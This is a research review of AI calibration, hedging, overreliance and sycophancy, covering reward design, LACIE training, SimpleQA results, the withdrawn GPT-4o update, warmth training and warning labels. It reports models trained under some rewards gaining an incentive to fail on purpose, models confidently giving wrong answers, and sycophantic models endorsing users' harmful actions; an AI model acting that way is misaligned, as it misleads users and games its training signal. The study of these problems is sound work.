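The third row follows from the arithmetic. With a double penalty, an honest model that is 40% sure has an expected score of 0.4 − 2 × 0.24 = −0.08, while a model that fails on purpose scores zero. Failing on purpose scores higher on average whenever the model's chance of being right is below 50%, which is why the hard questions lost the largest share of right answers. Some models ended up replying "Unknown" with zero confidence, which misleads nobody but deprives the user of every answer the model could have got right.

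The damage varied unpredictably between subjects. Doubling the penalty barely changed accuracy on one set of mathematics problems but reduced it to almost nothing on another, so a developer who tested the reward only on the first set would have thought it safe.

Tan and colleagues also prove which reward functions give a model no incentive to fail on purpose. One of them uses a single Brier penalty. Others punish overconfidence more than underconfidence, or the reverse, and in most tests they shifted models in the intended direction. A developer might want a model to lean towards caution on questions about drug doses, for example. But the function that most favours caution cut accuracy on the easy problems in one mathematics set from 53% to 33%, even though in theory it never rewards failure. Models trained on right answers alone kept their accuracy but were the most overconfident.

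### Training a model for its listener

A reader who sees only prose judges confidence by tone and detail as well as by phrases such as "I'm not sure". Stengel-Eskin and colleagues therefore trained models on how their replies come across. Their method, LACIE (for "listener-aware calibration"), works as follows:

1. A model answers each of 10,000 trivia questions ten times.
2. A second model plays the listener. It reads each reply with the answer itself blanked out, so that it has to judge by the wording, and decides whether to accept it.
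3. Software checks the original answers against a key. The best outcomes are a right answer accepted and a wrong answer rejected. A right answer rejected is worse, and a wrong answer accepted is worst.
4. Training makes the model more likely to write the better reply in each pair.

The models were asked which Michelle Pfeiffer film a Coolio song had helped. The original model confidently told a false story about the wrong film. The trained model also got the film wrong but wrote, "I think it was a Batman movie. But I'm not too sure." It also started saying "I don't know", although none of its training examples did.

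The researchers then replaced the simulated listener with five people recruited online, who accepted or rejected answers that supposedly came from a teammate in a trivia game. The researchers excluded questions from the analysis if the people already knew the answers.

| | Original model | After LACIE |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | 32 of 42 (76%) | 17 of 41 (41%) |
| Right answers accepted | 31 of 37 (84%) | 30 of 37 (81%) |

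(The totals are inferred from the published counts, and the wrong answers may include a few replies that gave no answer.)

In this test, acceptance of wrong answers fell by almost half while acceptance of right answers hardly changed, which is what a safeguard against overreliance should achieve. However, five people judging about 80 answers from each model is too small a sample to show how large the effect would be among the public. The model, Mistral-7B, was also wrong more than half the time, so there were many errors for hedges to flag.

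The results look less impressive for models closer to the ones people use. When the simulated listener judged the chat version of Llama 3 70B, LACIE raised the share of accepted answers that were right from 76% to 79%, but lowered the share of right answers that were accepted from 98% to 87%. That version was already much more accurate before LACIE training, so the listener had fewer wrong answers to reject and more right ones it could reject by mistake.

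LACIE also rewards a model for persuading the listener when its answer is right. The trained model added more detail and took a more authoritative tone, in one case explaining its answer with "Pearl Harbor. Duh." When such a model is confident but wrong, the same detail and tone could make its error more convincing.

### Putting the right words to the number

Even a model that estimates its own confidence accurately has to put that estimate into words. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) gave nine models, including GPT-5.4, sets of simulated predictions about events such as floods and cancer. The models had to pick one phrase for how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and another for how certain the prediction was. They usually picked the same phrase when asked again, but they often gave the stronger phrase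 to the lower of two probabilities. They did worse at describing certainty than likelihood. Supplying the exact figures did not solve the problem, so choosing the words seems to be a separate difficulty. However, these models were describing someone else's predictions, and they might do better or worse with their own doubts.

Fine-tuning, meaning extra training on selected examples, can improve the wording of a model's hedges. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues describe Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, a method by Eikema and colleagues that improved the calibration of models' hedges. A faithful hedge matches the model's internal uncertainty, which is a weaker standard than being right about when to hedge. If a model has low internal uncertainty about the wrong baggage rule, it is still faithful when it states that rule without a hedge.

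In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026) rewrite a model's answers without changing the model. Their system estimates how confident an answer sounds, then corrects that estimate using a record of how often answers that sounded similarly confident were right. It looks up hedges that convey the corrected level of confidence, and another model adds them to the answer. If answers that sound 90% sure have been right only 55% of the time, "a power bank is fine in the hold" might become "a power bank may be fine in the hold". On question types for which the system had such a record, this improved calibration by up to 58%. A company could use the system with a model it cannot retrain.

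The correction applies the same curve to every answer, so it can remove a model's overall overconfidence without making its confidence scores better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

Most of the evidence for all these methods comes from benchmarks and not from human readers:

| Method | Who or what judged the results |
|---|---|
| Threshold rule stated in the question | Answer keys |
| Brier penalty and related rewards | Answer keys |
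| LACIE | Answer keys, a simulated listener and five people |
| Rewriting with matched hedges | Answer keys, with language models judging how confident the text sounded |

The gap matters because a scoring formula doesn't capture how people respond to stated confidence. The model trained by Damani and colleagues gives its confidence as a number, and someone still has to decide how to show it. People tend to rely less on answers that open by admitting doubt, so turning an accurate "60%" into "I'm not sure" could lead some of them to reject an answer that is more likely right than wrong. Testing these methods properly would mean showing people answers to the same questions from the original and retrained models, and recording how many right and wrong answers they accept from each.

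### How often leading models bluff

Kalai and colleagues ran four leading models of late 2025 on SimpleQA, whose questions are mostly obscure. They also tried a simple safeguard, in which the model answers twice, compares the two answers, and says it doesn't know if they disagree. The published scores imply these results for every 100 questions, give or take one for rounding:

| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right, with check | Wrong, with check | Declined, with check |
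|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 28 | 1 | 61 | 9 | 30 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 44 | 7 | 42 | 14 | 44 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 47 | 4 | 36 | 15 | 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 30 | 33 | 34 | 20 | 46 |

Claude Opus 4.5 had the fewest right answers but declined a third of the questions. Gemini 3 Pro knew far more and almost never declined, so the two gave about the same number of wrong answers. (The researchers used each model's default settings and did not intend a fair contest between them.)

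Comparing two answers removed between a third and two-thirds of the errors. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, users accepted 80% of the assistant's wrong answers. If users did the same with GPT-5, this check would cut accepted errors from about 35 to 11 per 100 questions, but it would also remove 7 right answers. As with hedges, users might then accept a larger share of the remaining errors. The check also lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who adopted it would fall in the usual rankings.

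Instructions alone also helped. When the prompt included a rule that declining to answer earned half a point, right answers minus wrong ones rose from 5 to 18 per 100 for GPT-5 and from 2 to 22 for Grok 4. A company could put a similar rule in its system prompt without retraining the model.

When the prompt set the threshold at 75%, with the matching penalty of 3 points for a wrong answer, all four models scored below zero. This means that fewer than 75% of the answers each model gave were right, and that each would have done better by declining every question. All four also scored below zero at 90%. They declined more often as the threshold rose, but not nearly often enough to avoid negative scores.

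GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, showed a similar pattern on AA-Omniscience, a knowledge test from the evaluation company Artificial Analysis. According to the website Live in the Future, it got 57% of the questions right, a record at the time, but had a "hallucination rate" of nearly nine in ten. That rate is the share of the questions it failed to get right on which it gave a wrong answer instead of declining. Out of every 100 questions, then, it answered 57 correctly and about 38 wrongly, and declined about 5. Developers have since replaced all five of these models, and their successors may be better at declining, but GPT-5.5 shows that a model can set a record for correct answers and still rarely decline the questions it can't answer correctly.

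### Long answers, new subjects and needless refusals

Nearly all of this research uses questions with one short answer, but a chatbot's reply may contain dozens of claims. If a biography makes 20 claims, each with an independent 98% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is only 67%. Labeling the biography "67% confident" would be honest, but it would make a mostly sound text look doubtful without showing which sentence to check. Kalai and colleagues say it would be natural to count degrees of error, but their scoring rule treats a reply with one false date the same as one that is entirely made up. Tan and colleagues cite a newer method that attaches a confidence score to every sentence and grades each score. That would point to the doubtful sentence, but training this way requires a person or a program to judge whether each sentence is true.

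Calibration is also least dependable where users need it most. A company can measure how often its model is right about baggage rules and adjust the model's confidence to match, but it can't do this for subjects it didn't think to test. Web search fills some of the gaps, but Kalai and colleagues note that right-or-wrong grading still rewards guessing when the search finds nothing conclusive.

Developers also have to decide what counts as a good answer when the model lacks the information. Tan and colleagues leave open whether it should say so with full confidence or offer its best guess with confidence near zero. A guess gives the user something to investigate, but the user may copy it without checking.

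Finally, a model that declines to answer too often isn't much use. On a test of common misconceptions, LACIE raised a model's truthfulness score from 0.27 to 0.55, while its score for informativeness fell from 0.99 to 0.90. That seems worthwhile for a model so often wrong, but withholding answers becomes less worthwhile as models improve. In the SimpleQA test, comparing two answers made GPT-5 withhold about one in seven of its right answers and about two-thirds of its wrong ones. If the check had the same effect on a chatbot that was right 95% of the time, it would withhold about 13 right answers in every 100 questions to prevent 3 wrong ones. It would probably withhold fewer right answers than that, because a model is more likely to give the same answer twice when the question is easy.

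## Can a model be trained not to flatter users, and does that change what users believe?

Developers can train a model to flatter users less, and a model's response to a quarrel affects how sure people are that they were in the right. But a model that yields to users less often may also ignore good corrections. Training a model to express uncertainty accurately doesn't solve the problem, because a sycophantic model may give a traveller the right rule about power banks, which needs no hedge, and still abandon it when the traveller objects.

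### How approval becomes a training target

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people pick the better of two replies. A second model, called the reward model, learns from their choices to score replies, and developers use those scores to train the chatbot. If people tend to prefer replies that agree with them, the reward model scores agreeing replies higher and the chatbot learns to agree.

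Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out mathematically when this happens. In the simplest case, a user states a false belief, and every reply that agrees with it scores higher than every correction by the same amount. Then:

odds of agreeing after training = odds before × e^(β × score gap)

Here *e* is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, not the error rate, and β is how hard training pushes towards high scores. Suppose the model agreed with the false belief 20% of the time before training, and agreeing replies score one point higher than corrections. After training, it will agree 40% of the time with β = 1 and 65% with β = 2. If corrections score higher instead, training will make the model agree less often, by the same formula. A model that almost never agreed before training will barely change. With β = 1, a rate of 0.1% rises to about 0.3%.

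Real scores vary from reply to reply. When training optimizes only weakly for the score, the difference in average score between agreeing and other replies determines whether the model learns to agree more or less often. Under strong optimization, a few agreeing replies with extremely high scores can outweigh the average.

To see how common such score gaps are, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions to which a user had added a wrong belief or an unjustified challenge. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. When the researchers sampled several replies and kept the highest-scoring one, agreement rose on those prompts and fell on the rest. Preference training therefore favoured correcting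 the user on most of the prompts tested.

People who rate replies may prefer agreement because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's misconception. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this bias is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the reply. They haven't tested this, but chatbot users rate replies to their own prompts when they click the thumbs-up button.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

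In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The explanation is plausible, but OpenAI called it an early assessment and did not report how much each change contributed.

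The update had done well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small number of users who tried it before launch seemed to like it. Their approval was a poor check, because training had rewarded the model for being liked. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy and released the update based on the positive results.

OpenAI first changed the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly. The next day it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. It then promised to test for sycophancy before launches and to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it had said it would refine its training techniques and system prompts to steer the model away from sycophancy.

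### Training against sycophancy

One remedy is to subtract points from a reply's reward when it agrees with a false belief. Shapira and colleagues calculate the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement. In the example above, that penalty is one point, which would keep the model's agreement at 20%. They have not tried this penalty in training, but they cite Papadatos and Freedman, who reduced sycophancy by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward.

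The penalty requires software that can detect when a reply agrees with the user, which is hard when the agreement is only implied. The developer must also know which users are wrong, because penalizing agreement with every user would discourage the model from telling people they are right when they are.

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, used examples of better behaviour instead. For *How people ask Claude for personal guidance*, it sampled conversations from March and April 2026 and selected those in which people wanted advice about their own lives. An automatic classifier then checked whether Claude pushed back, held its position when challenged, kept its praise in proportion and spoke frankly. Anthropic reports sycophancy in 9% of these conversations overall, 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality (quoted in Willison, 2026).

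Analytics Vidhya's *How People are Figuring Out Life With Claude* reports that Anthropic next identified the kinds of pressure that led Claude to give way, such as criticism of its first assessment or a lot of one-sided detail. Anthropic then wrote artificial relationship scenarios for training. Claude produced two replies to each, and another copy of Claude graded them against a description of ideal behaviour. To test the result, Anthropic gave its new models earlier conversations in which Claude had been sycophantic.

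Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 in relationship guidance and also improved in other areas. This is encouraging evidence that training can reduce flattery. However, Anthropic evaluated its own models, and two versions of a model usually differ in more than one part of their training, so the new training scenarios may not account for the whole improvement.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven older models, including GPT-5, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7. The test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Reddit users had blamed the writer in every post chosen, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases on average. The models also endorsed 47% of a set of statements about harmful, deceptive or illegal actions,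 not counting replies that took no clear position. These rates are not comparable with Anthropic's, because they measure how often models endorse what someone did, while Anthropic's measure how often models fail to push back during a conversation.

### What agreement does to people in a quarrel

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in total. In two of them, participants imagined being the person Reddit users had judged to be at fault in one of four quarrels, and read a reply that either took their side or told them they were wrong. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their past with a chatbot for eight turns. The table shows how much higher or lower people's ratings were, on a seven-point scale, when the AI took their side than when it disapproved.

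| | Imagined quarrel, first experiment | Imagined quarrel, second experiment | Own quarrel, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.04 | +1.53 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 | −1.03 | −0.49 |

Participants who imagined a quarrel also wrote a message to the other person. They apologized or admitted fault in 75% of messages after the disapproving reply and in 50% after the agreeable one. A friendlier tone did not significantly change people's judgements of the quarrel, and neither did being told that the reply came from a human rather than an AI.

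It is hard to know how much of the difference is due to flattery, because some of it may have come from the comparison chatbot's criticism. In the study's preprint, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) say that for the live chats they instructed one version of GPT-4o to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite. They did not include a neutral version because, when they tried one, people often took its replies as mild approval.

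In the live chats, nobody knew who had been at fault, and the disapproving chatbot criticized everyone, whether or not they had done anything wrong. The experiment therefore shows that a chatbot's verdict can change how people see their own quarrels, but not that the people with the agreeable chatbot ended up with less accurate beliefs. The imagined quarrels are better evidence of overreliance, if one accepts the Reddit users' judgement as correct.

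A smaller experiment, reported in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene, 2026), used a task with expert answers. Sixty people ranked items by their usefulness in imagined survival situations, discussed their rankings with GPT-4o, and then submitted final ones. People whose first rankings had more errors got advice with more errors, and the more of their errors GPT-4o repeated, the worse their final rankings were. Some situations may have been hard for both the person and the model, which would produce a similar pattern. Still, the result suggests that making users answer first is risky if the product then shows their answer to a sycophantic model. The model may repeat the answer, which would look to the user like independent confirmation.

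Koyuturk and colleagues also taught half the participants to ask for criticism and keep their own assumptions out of their prompts. Afterward, GPT-4o was less likely to give a user's wrong item the same rank as the user had, but it repeated no fewer of their wrong items overall.

### Three weeks with an agreeable chatbot

*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one. Its five studies had 3,075 participants in total.

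The first three studies examined what people want from advice and what they get. People said they wanted emotional support and recognition from friends and family much more than from AI. But those who discussed a personal problem with the sycophantic chatbot rated it higher on both than users of the neutral chatbot rated theirs, though no higher on practical information. They also felt more certain about what to do. In the third study, these people expected it to take slightly more effort to make a friend or relative understand the same problem, and felt more strongly that they had already discussed it enough.

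The fourth study lasted three weeks. Its 1,364 participants either had no AI or held twelve conversations with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot. The researchers chose topics in which the user might be acting unwisely, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, so that uncritical support could do harm. People with the neutral chatbot preferred to take problems to friends and family rather than to the chatbot. This preference was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale among people with the sycophantic chatbot. They also reported slightly less satisfaction with their social lives (5.51 against 5.70), although they spent about as much time with others.

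Compared with the neutral chatbot, the sycophantic chatbot did not significantly change people's intellectual humility, their certainty about their own views, or how favourably they compared themselves with the average person. In an additional experiment with 1,099 people, discussing a conflict once with the sycophantic chatbot did not lead people to blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. This suggests that criticism from the disapproving chatbot may explain much of the effect that Cheng and colleagues found, although the two teams asked different questions. People who used the sycophantic chatbot did report stronger intentions to act on its advice, which matters if the advice is bad.

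In the fifth study, 500 people had a short conversation with each of the three unlabeled chatbots and chose one to continue with. The sycophantic chatbot was chosen 54.6% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it were more likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice. A company that lets customers choose a personality, or that trains on their choices, would therefore get more sycophancy. The researchers conclude that offering a choice of styles is unlikely to be enough and that prevention will probably depend mainly on changing the model.

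*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) examined discussions on a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Many users found the flattery irritating or dangerous, but some who were isolated or coping with trauma sought it out for emotional support. The researchers argue that removing it entirely may be a mistake. In the three-week trial, however, the sycophantic chatbot did no more for people's emotional well-being than the neutral or challenging one. A model can also comfort someone without endorsing what they plan to do.

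Both Cheng and colleagues and Ibrahim and colleagues controlled the chatbots' behaviour by instructing GPT-4o, not by training new models. Ibrahim and colleagues needed a second step to remove validating language from the first reply and make the chatbot neutral. Their results show how users respond to a change in behaviour, but not whether any training method can produce that change. Anthropic's figures show that a trained model flatters less, but not how this affected its users. None of these studies compared the beliefs people formed using a model before it was trained against sycophancy with those they formed using it afterwards.

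### Training a model to be warm

Companies may want a chatbot to seem warm without flattering users. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, three of the researchers behind the three-week trial, tested whether this is possible in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026). They took replies from 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite them in a warmer style without changing their meaning. They then fine-tuned five models, including GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies and tested them on questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

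| What the user's message contained | Increase in errors after warmth training (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Only the question | 7.4 |
| The question and an expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| The question and a wrong belief | 11.0 |
| The question, a wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Warmth training raised the error rate even when users expressed no opinion, so sycophancy explains only part of the harm. The error rate rose further when users were sad or mistaken, and mistaken users are probably the least likely to notice the model's errors. In the imagined quarrels, a friendly tone alone had not changed people's judgements. Warmth training therefore seems dangerous because it changes what the model says, not only how friendly it sounds.

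To check that fine-tuning itself was not the cause, the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. These models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than before. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, apart from the smallest model on one test. A developer who relied on those tests could easily miss the problem.

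Instructing a model through its system prompt to be warm had similar but smaller and less consistent effects. Ibrahim and colleagues do not claim that every way of making a model warmer has these effects. They suggest, but have not tested, rewarding warmth and accuracy together or training on examples of people who disagree kindly, as skilled therapists do.

### Less sycophantic, or only more stubborn?

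A model can score well on a sycophancy test by never changing its answers. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested for this using difficult multiple-choice questions. They added a suggestion to each question and attributed it either to the user or to a credible source, such as an expert, a textbook or a lookup tool. The suggestion was wrong on half the questions, where the model had first answered correctly, and right on the other half, where the model had first answered incorrectly.

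| | Followed the user's suggestion | Followed a credible source |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 21% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 98% |

Opus 5 looks far better in the first column alone, but it also ignored most suggestions from credible sources, including correct ones. Each model followed the credible source about 1.3 times as often as it followed the user, so by this measure Opus 5 was no better at taking the source into account. It was less likely to follow either one, much as a user who sees a stern general warning becomes warier of both good and bad advice.

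(The 78% for Sonnet 5 is not a pure measure of sycophancy either, because half of the suggestions it could follow were correct.)

The same thing happened when the researchers tried to reduce sycophancy within a single model. System prompts that warned only about deferring to the user also made models less likely to follow credible sources, and the two effects were closely correlated. The researchers also took two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and set 1,000 of each model's billions of weights to zero, choosing them only for their role in sycophancy. The models then deferred to users less often and performed almost as well on unrelated tasks, but they also accepted fewer correct answers from reliable sources.

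Models may agree with mistaken users on factual questions largely because they misjudge how much a claim is worth as evidence, and not mainly to win approval. When researchers told models that only an independent grader would see the answer, the models followed users' false beliefs about as often as before. When the user and a credible source suggested different wrong answers, models that changed their answer sided more often with the source. However, Shapira and colleagues found no consistent sign that the same mechanism makes models praise people too much or approve too readily of what they do, so training that fixes one kind of sycophancy may not fix the others.

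Training should therefore aim for a model that resists unwarranted pressure but still changes its answer when given good evidence. If the chatbot has given the right rule and the traveller replies that nobody minded last time, it should keep its answer. If it has wrongly said that the hold is fine and the traveller pastes in the airline's rule on lithium batteries, it should correct itself. Training examples could include both situations, so that a model can't score well by always agreeing or always refusing to change its answer.

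Tests should also report both how often a model gives way to an unsupported objection and how often it accepts a well-supported correction. Shapira and colleagues argue that a change of answer should be judged by the evidence available at the time, not by whether the new answer turns out to be right, since a reliable source is sometimes wrong and a guess is sometimes correct. Cases with partial support are harder to judge. If the traveller claims to work as a baggage handler, the chatbot can't verify it, and a developer has to decide how much weight to give such a claim when the answer concerns a fire risk on an aircraft.

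## Which lever prevents more harm when both are aimed at the same problem?

Changing the model looks more effective than changing the interface against flattery, and probably against factual errors. For protecting people's skills, the evidence for interface design is stronger. These judgements are tentative because most experiments test only one lever, so comparing the two usually means comparing results from different studies.

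### Warning labels on a flattering chatbot

The closest thing to a direct test concerns sycophancy. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o for eight turns. A system prompt told the model to take the user's side. Everyone talked to the same sycophantic chatbot, and only the banner above the chat varied:

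- One group saw no banner.
- One saw "This chatbot is AI, not human."
- One saw a warning that the chatbot might agree with them and validate them even when they were wrong.
- One saw the same warning with an added sentence about harm to people's relationships and well-being.

The table shows each banner's effect as Cohen's d. This is the difference between two groups' average ratings divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much people's ratings vary. Researchers usually call a d of 0.2 small.

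| Compared with no banner | AI disclosure | Sycophancy warning | Warning with harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot's morals | No clear effect | −0.18* | −0.16* |
| Trust in its performance | No clear effect | −0.11* | −0.11* |
| How objective it seemed | No clear effect | −0.11* | −0.11* |
| Likelihood of using it again | No clear effect | −0.15* | −0.11* |
| Belief that they were in the right | −0.05 | −0.08 | −0.09 |
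| Intention to repair the relationship | +0.03 | +0.06 | −0.01 |

(An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.)

The explicit warnings made people slightly warier of the chatbot but did not reliably change what they thought about their quarrel. A small benefit is still possible. Ibrahim and colleagues decided in advance to conclude that a label did not help only if the data ruled out an improvement of 0.15 or more. The 95% confidence intervals for the two explicit warnings' effects on people's belief that they were in the right include improvements of up to 0.19 and 0.20.

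The warnings also didn't change how understood and validated people felt, and the researchers suggest that flattery may work through those feelings. Or people may believe such warnings about others but not about themselves. The warnings might still help by discouraging people from coming back, but an experiment with one conversation per person can't test this.

Cheng and colleagues tested a change in the chatbot's behaviour, using live chats with the same format and the same two outcome measures. When the chatbot disapproved of users instead of taking their side, users were less convinced that they were in the right, by 1.04 points on a seven-point scale, and more willing to repair the relationship, by 0.49 points.

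Comparing the two studies requires converting the label effects into points. On a scale from 1 to 7, the standard deviation can't be much more than 3, which would require half the answers at each extreme. Even the most favourable end of the interval, a d of 0.20, therefore equals at most about 0.6 points. With a more ordinary standard deviation of 1.5, it equals 0.3. Reversing the chatbot's verdict thus changed people's belief that they were in the right more than any of the labels plausibly did. The difference is less certain for willingness to repair, where the most favourable d for a label is 0.17, or about a quarter of a point with a standard deviation of 1.5.

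But this comparison overstates the benefit of changing the model, because Cheng and colleagues' disapproving chatbot criticized everyone, and the experiment that used a neutral chatbot instead found no effect on whom people blamed. Removing flattery may therefore change people's view of a quarrel by much less than a point, in which case a label would also have had little influence to remove. Both studies also controlled the chatbot with instructions, so neither tested training.

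### What happens to 1,000 answers

For factual errors, we can use the formula for accepted errors to compare the levers. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers with an error rate (*e*) of 10%, and users accept 60% of the wrong answers (*a*) and 90% of the right ones (*c*). These figures and the effects in the next table are invented.

| | Wrong answers given | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted |
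|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 60 | 810 |
| Friction cuts *a* to 45% and *c* to 80% | 100 | 45 | 720 |
| Training halves *e* to 5% | 50 | 30 | 855 |
| Training halves *e*, but *a* rises to 80% | 50 | 40 | 855 |
| Training cuts *e* to 8%, but *a* rises to 75% | 80 | 60 | 828 |

Friction stops users from accepting 15 errors but also leads them to reject 90 right answers, or six for every error prevented. It is worth having only if accepting an error does more than six times as much harm as rejecting a right answer.

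The assumed fall in *a* is realistic because forcing steps in the meal experiment reduced acceptance of wrong suggestions by the same proportion. The assumed fall in *c* may be too large. If *c* fell only to 85%, users would lose 45 right answers to friction, or three for every error prevented.

Halving the error rate does better on both counts, even if users relax and accept 80% of the errors that remain. The smaller improvement, to 8%, is more fragile because a rise in *a* from 60% to 75% cancels it completely. In general, the gain disappears when the new error rate multiplied by the new acceptance rate equals the old product, here 10% × 60%, or 6%. If training brings *e* below 6%, the chatbot makes fewer than 60 errors in 1,000 answers, so users can't accept as many as before even if they stop checking altogether. (The remaining errors could still do more harm if they were more serious.)

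The arithmetic doesn't show which change is easier to make. A product team can add a pause in an afternoon, but halving a model's error rate may require a new model. And most training against overconfidence or flattery isn't meant to make the model know more.

A better model makes it harder to justify adding friction to every reply. With *e* at 5%, the same friction would prevent only 7.5 accepted errors and lose 95 right answers, or nearly 13 for each error prevented. A product could instead add friction only to replies flagged as doubtful based on the model's uncertainty. The next table uses the two signals from the earlier hedging calculation and assumes that friction has the same effect on flagged replies as on any others.

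| Where the product adds friction, with *e* at 5% | Accepted errors prevented | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|
| Every reply | 7.5 | 95 |
| Replies flagged by a signal as good as GPT-5.5's in the puzzle | 5 | 39 |
| Replies flagged by a hypothetical, more selective signal | 5 | 2 |

The friction is identical in every row, so the improvement comes entirely from the signal, which depends on the model.

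### Do people check less when errors are rare?

The case for training depends partly on how far *a* rises as *e* falls. It will probably rise somewhat, because sensible users should check less as a chatbot improves. If a check takes effort the user values at $2 and the chance of error is 10%, checking is worthwhile only when the user stands to lose more than $20 from an error. If the chance of error is 5%, the potential loss has to exceed $40.

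Habit may lead users to rely on AI even more. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (Biswas, 2026) draws on research showing that people sharply lose trust in an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, and tend to favour its advice when they haven't seen one. As errors become rarer, more users will go a long time without noticing any. Dunning and colleagues' finding that people quickly came to overrely on a highly accurate system fits this pattern.

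The kind of error matters as well as the number. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) cites research in which people judged a predictive model less accurate when it failed on tasks described as easy than when it failed on difficult ones. A chatbot that no longer makes elementary mistakes but still gets many hard questions wrong may therefore seem more reliable than it is.

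Subtle errors are also harder to catch. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, some of which the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts caught 55% of the ratings that were off by four points, 41% of those off by three and 29% of those off by two. They caught 44% overall and wrongly objected to 10% of the AI's correct ratings.

At those rates, careful reviewing would seem increasingly pointless as the AI improved. Among 1,000 ratings with 100 errors, the experts would catch 44 and raise 90 false alarms, so a third of their objections would be justified. With only 10 errors, they would catch about 4 and raise 99 false alarms. Only about 4% of their objections would then be justified, which would give them good reason to stop acting on their suspicions.

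Some respondents to a survey in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) said they checked output when it looked suspicious. This habit would work against a chatbot that invents absurd facts but not against one whose rare mistakes look just like its right answers. The paper suggests that people may become more or less inclined to check as mistakes become fewer or subtler, but it does not test this.

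The evidence therefore gives reason to expect *a* to rise, but doesn't show by how much. The size of that rise could determine whether users are better off if a chatbot's error rate falls from 10% to 8%, but if the rate falls to 2%, it affects only how much they gain.

### When colleagues stop checking

People also learn from each other how much to check. Biswas's study, published in August 2026, simulates this process on a computer and contains no data from real users. In each of 100 rounds, 400 simulated workers each face a task. They can solve it alone, accept an AI's answer unchecked, or check the answer. Checking takes effort but reveals how good the answer was. Accepting an answer unchecked teaches the worker less and tends to leave too favourable an impression of the AI. Workers then update their beliefs about the AI and usually choose whichever option seems best.

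When the workers learned only from their own experience, a better AI produced these results on hard tasks:

| | Poor AI | Good AI |
|---|---|---|
| Overreliance score | 0.28 | 0.12 |
| Average accuracy | 0.52 | 0.84 |
| Relied on themselves when that was better | 26% | 5% |

(The overreliance score counts wrong answers accepted unchecked, as a share of all tasks. Partly right answers count as half.)

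Workers with the good AI almost never used their own judgement when they should have, but they accepted far fewer errors because the AI made far fewer. The simulation is a small example of how training can reduce harm while making people worse at catching the mistakes that remain.

Biswas then made workers more inclined to use the AI's answers unchecked when they saw colleagues doing so. With a poor AI and hard tasks, raising this social influence from zero to its highest setting cut checking from 29% of tasks to 0.2% and raised the overreliance score from 0.30 to 0.52. Letting workers learn from each other's results without this influence made their opinions of the AI more alike but did not raise average overreliance.

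When social pull was moderate, workers checked the AI on only 4% of tasks. Making checking much easier raised this to 12%, and weakening the pull by 40% raised it to 17%. Making colleagues' checking visible, which made checking attractive too, raised it to 100%.

Visible checking got a perfect score partly because Biswas made the good example more than three times as strong as the bad one. Weaker settings produced only a partial recovery. Biswas also assumed that people copy what they see, so the model can show the effects of copying but not how much real workers do it. The idea is still easy to try. A shared document could show which AI-written passages a colleague has checked, although readers might then rely on that check and skip their own.

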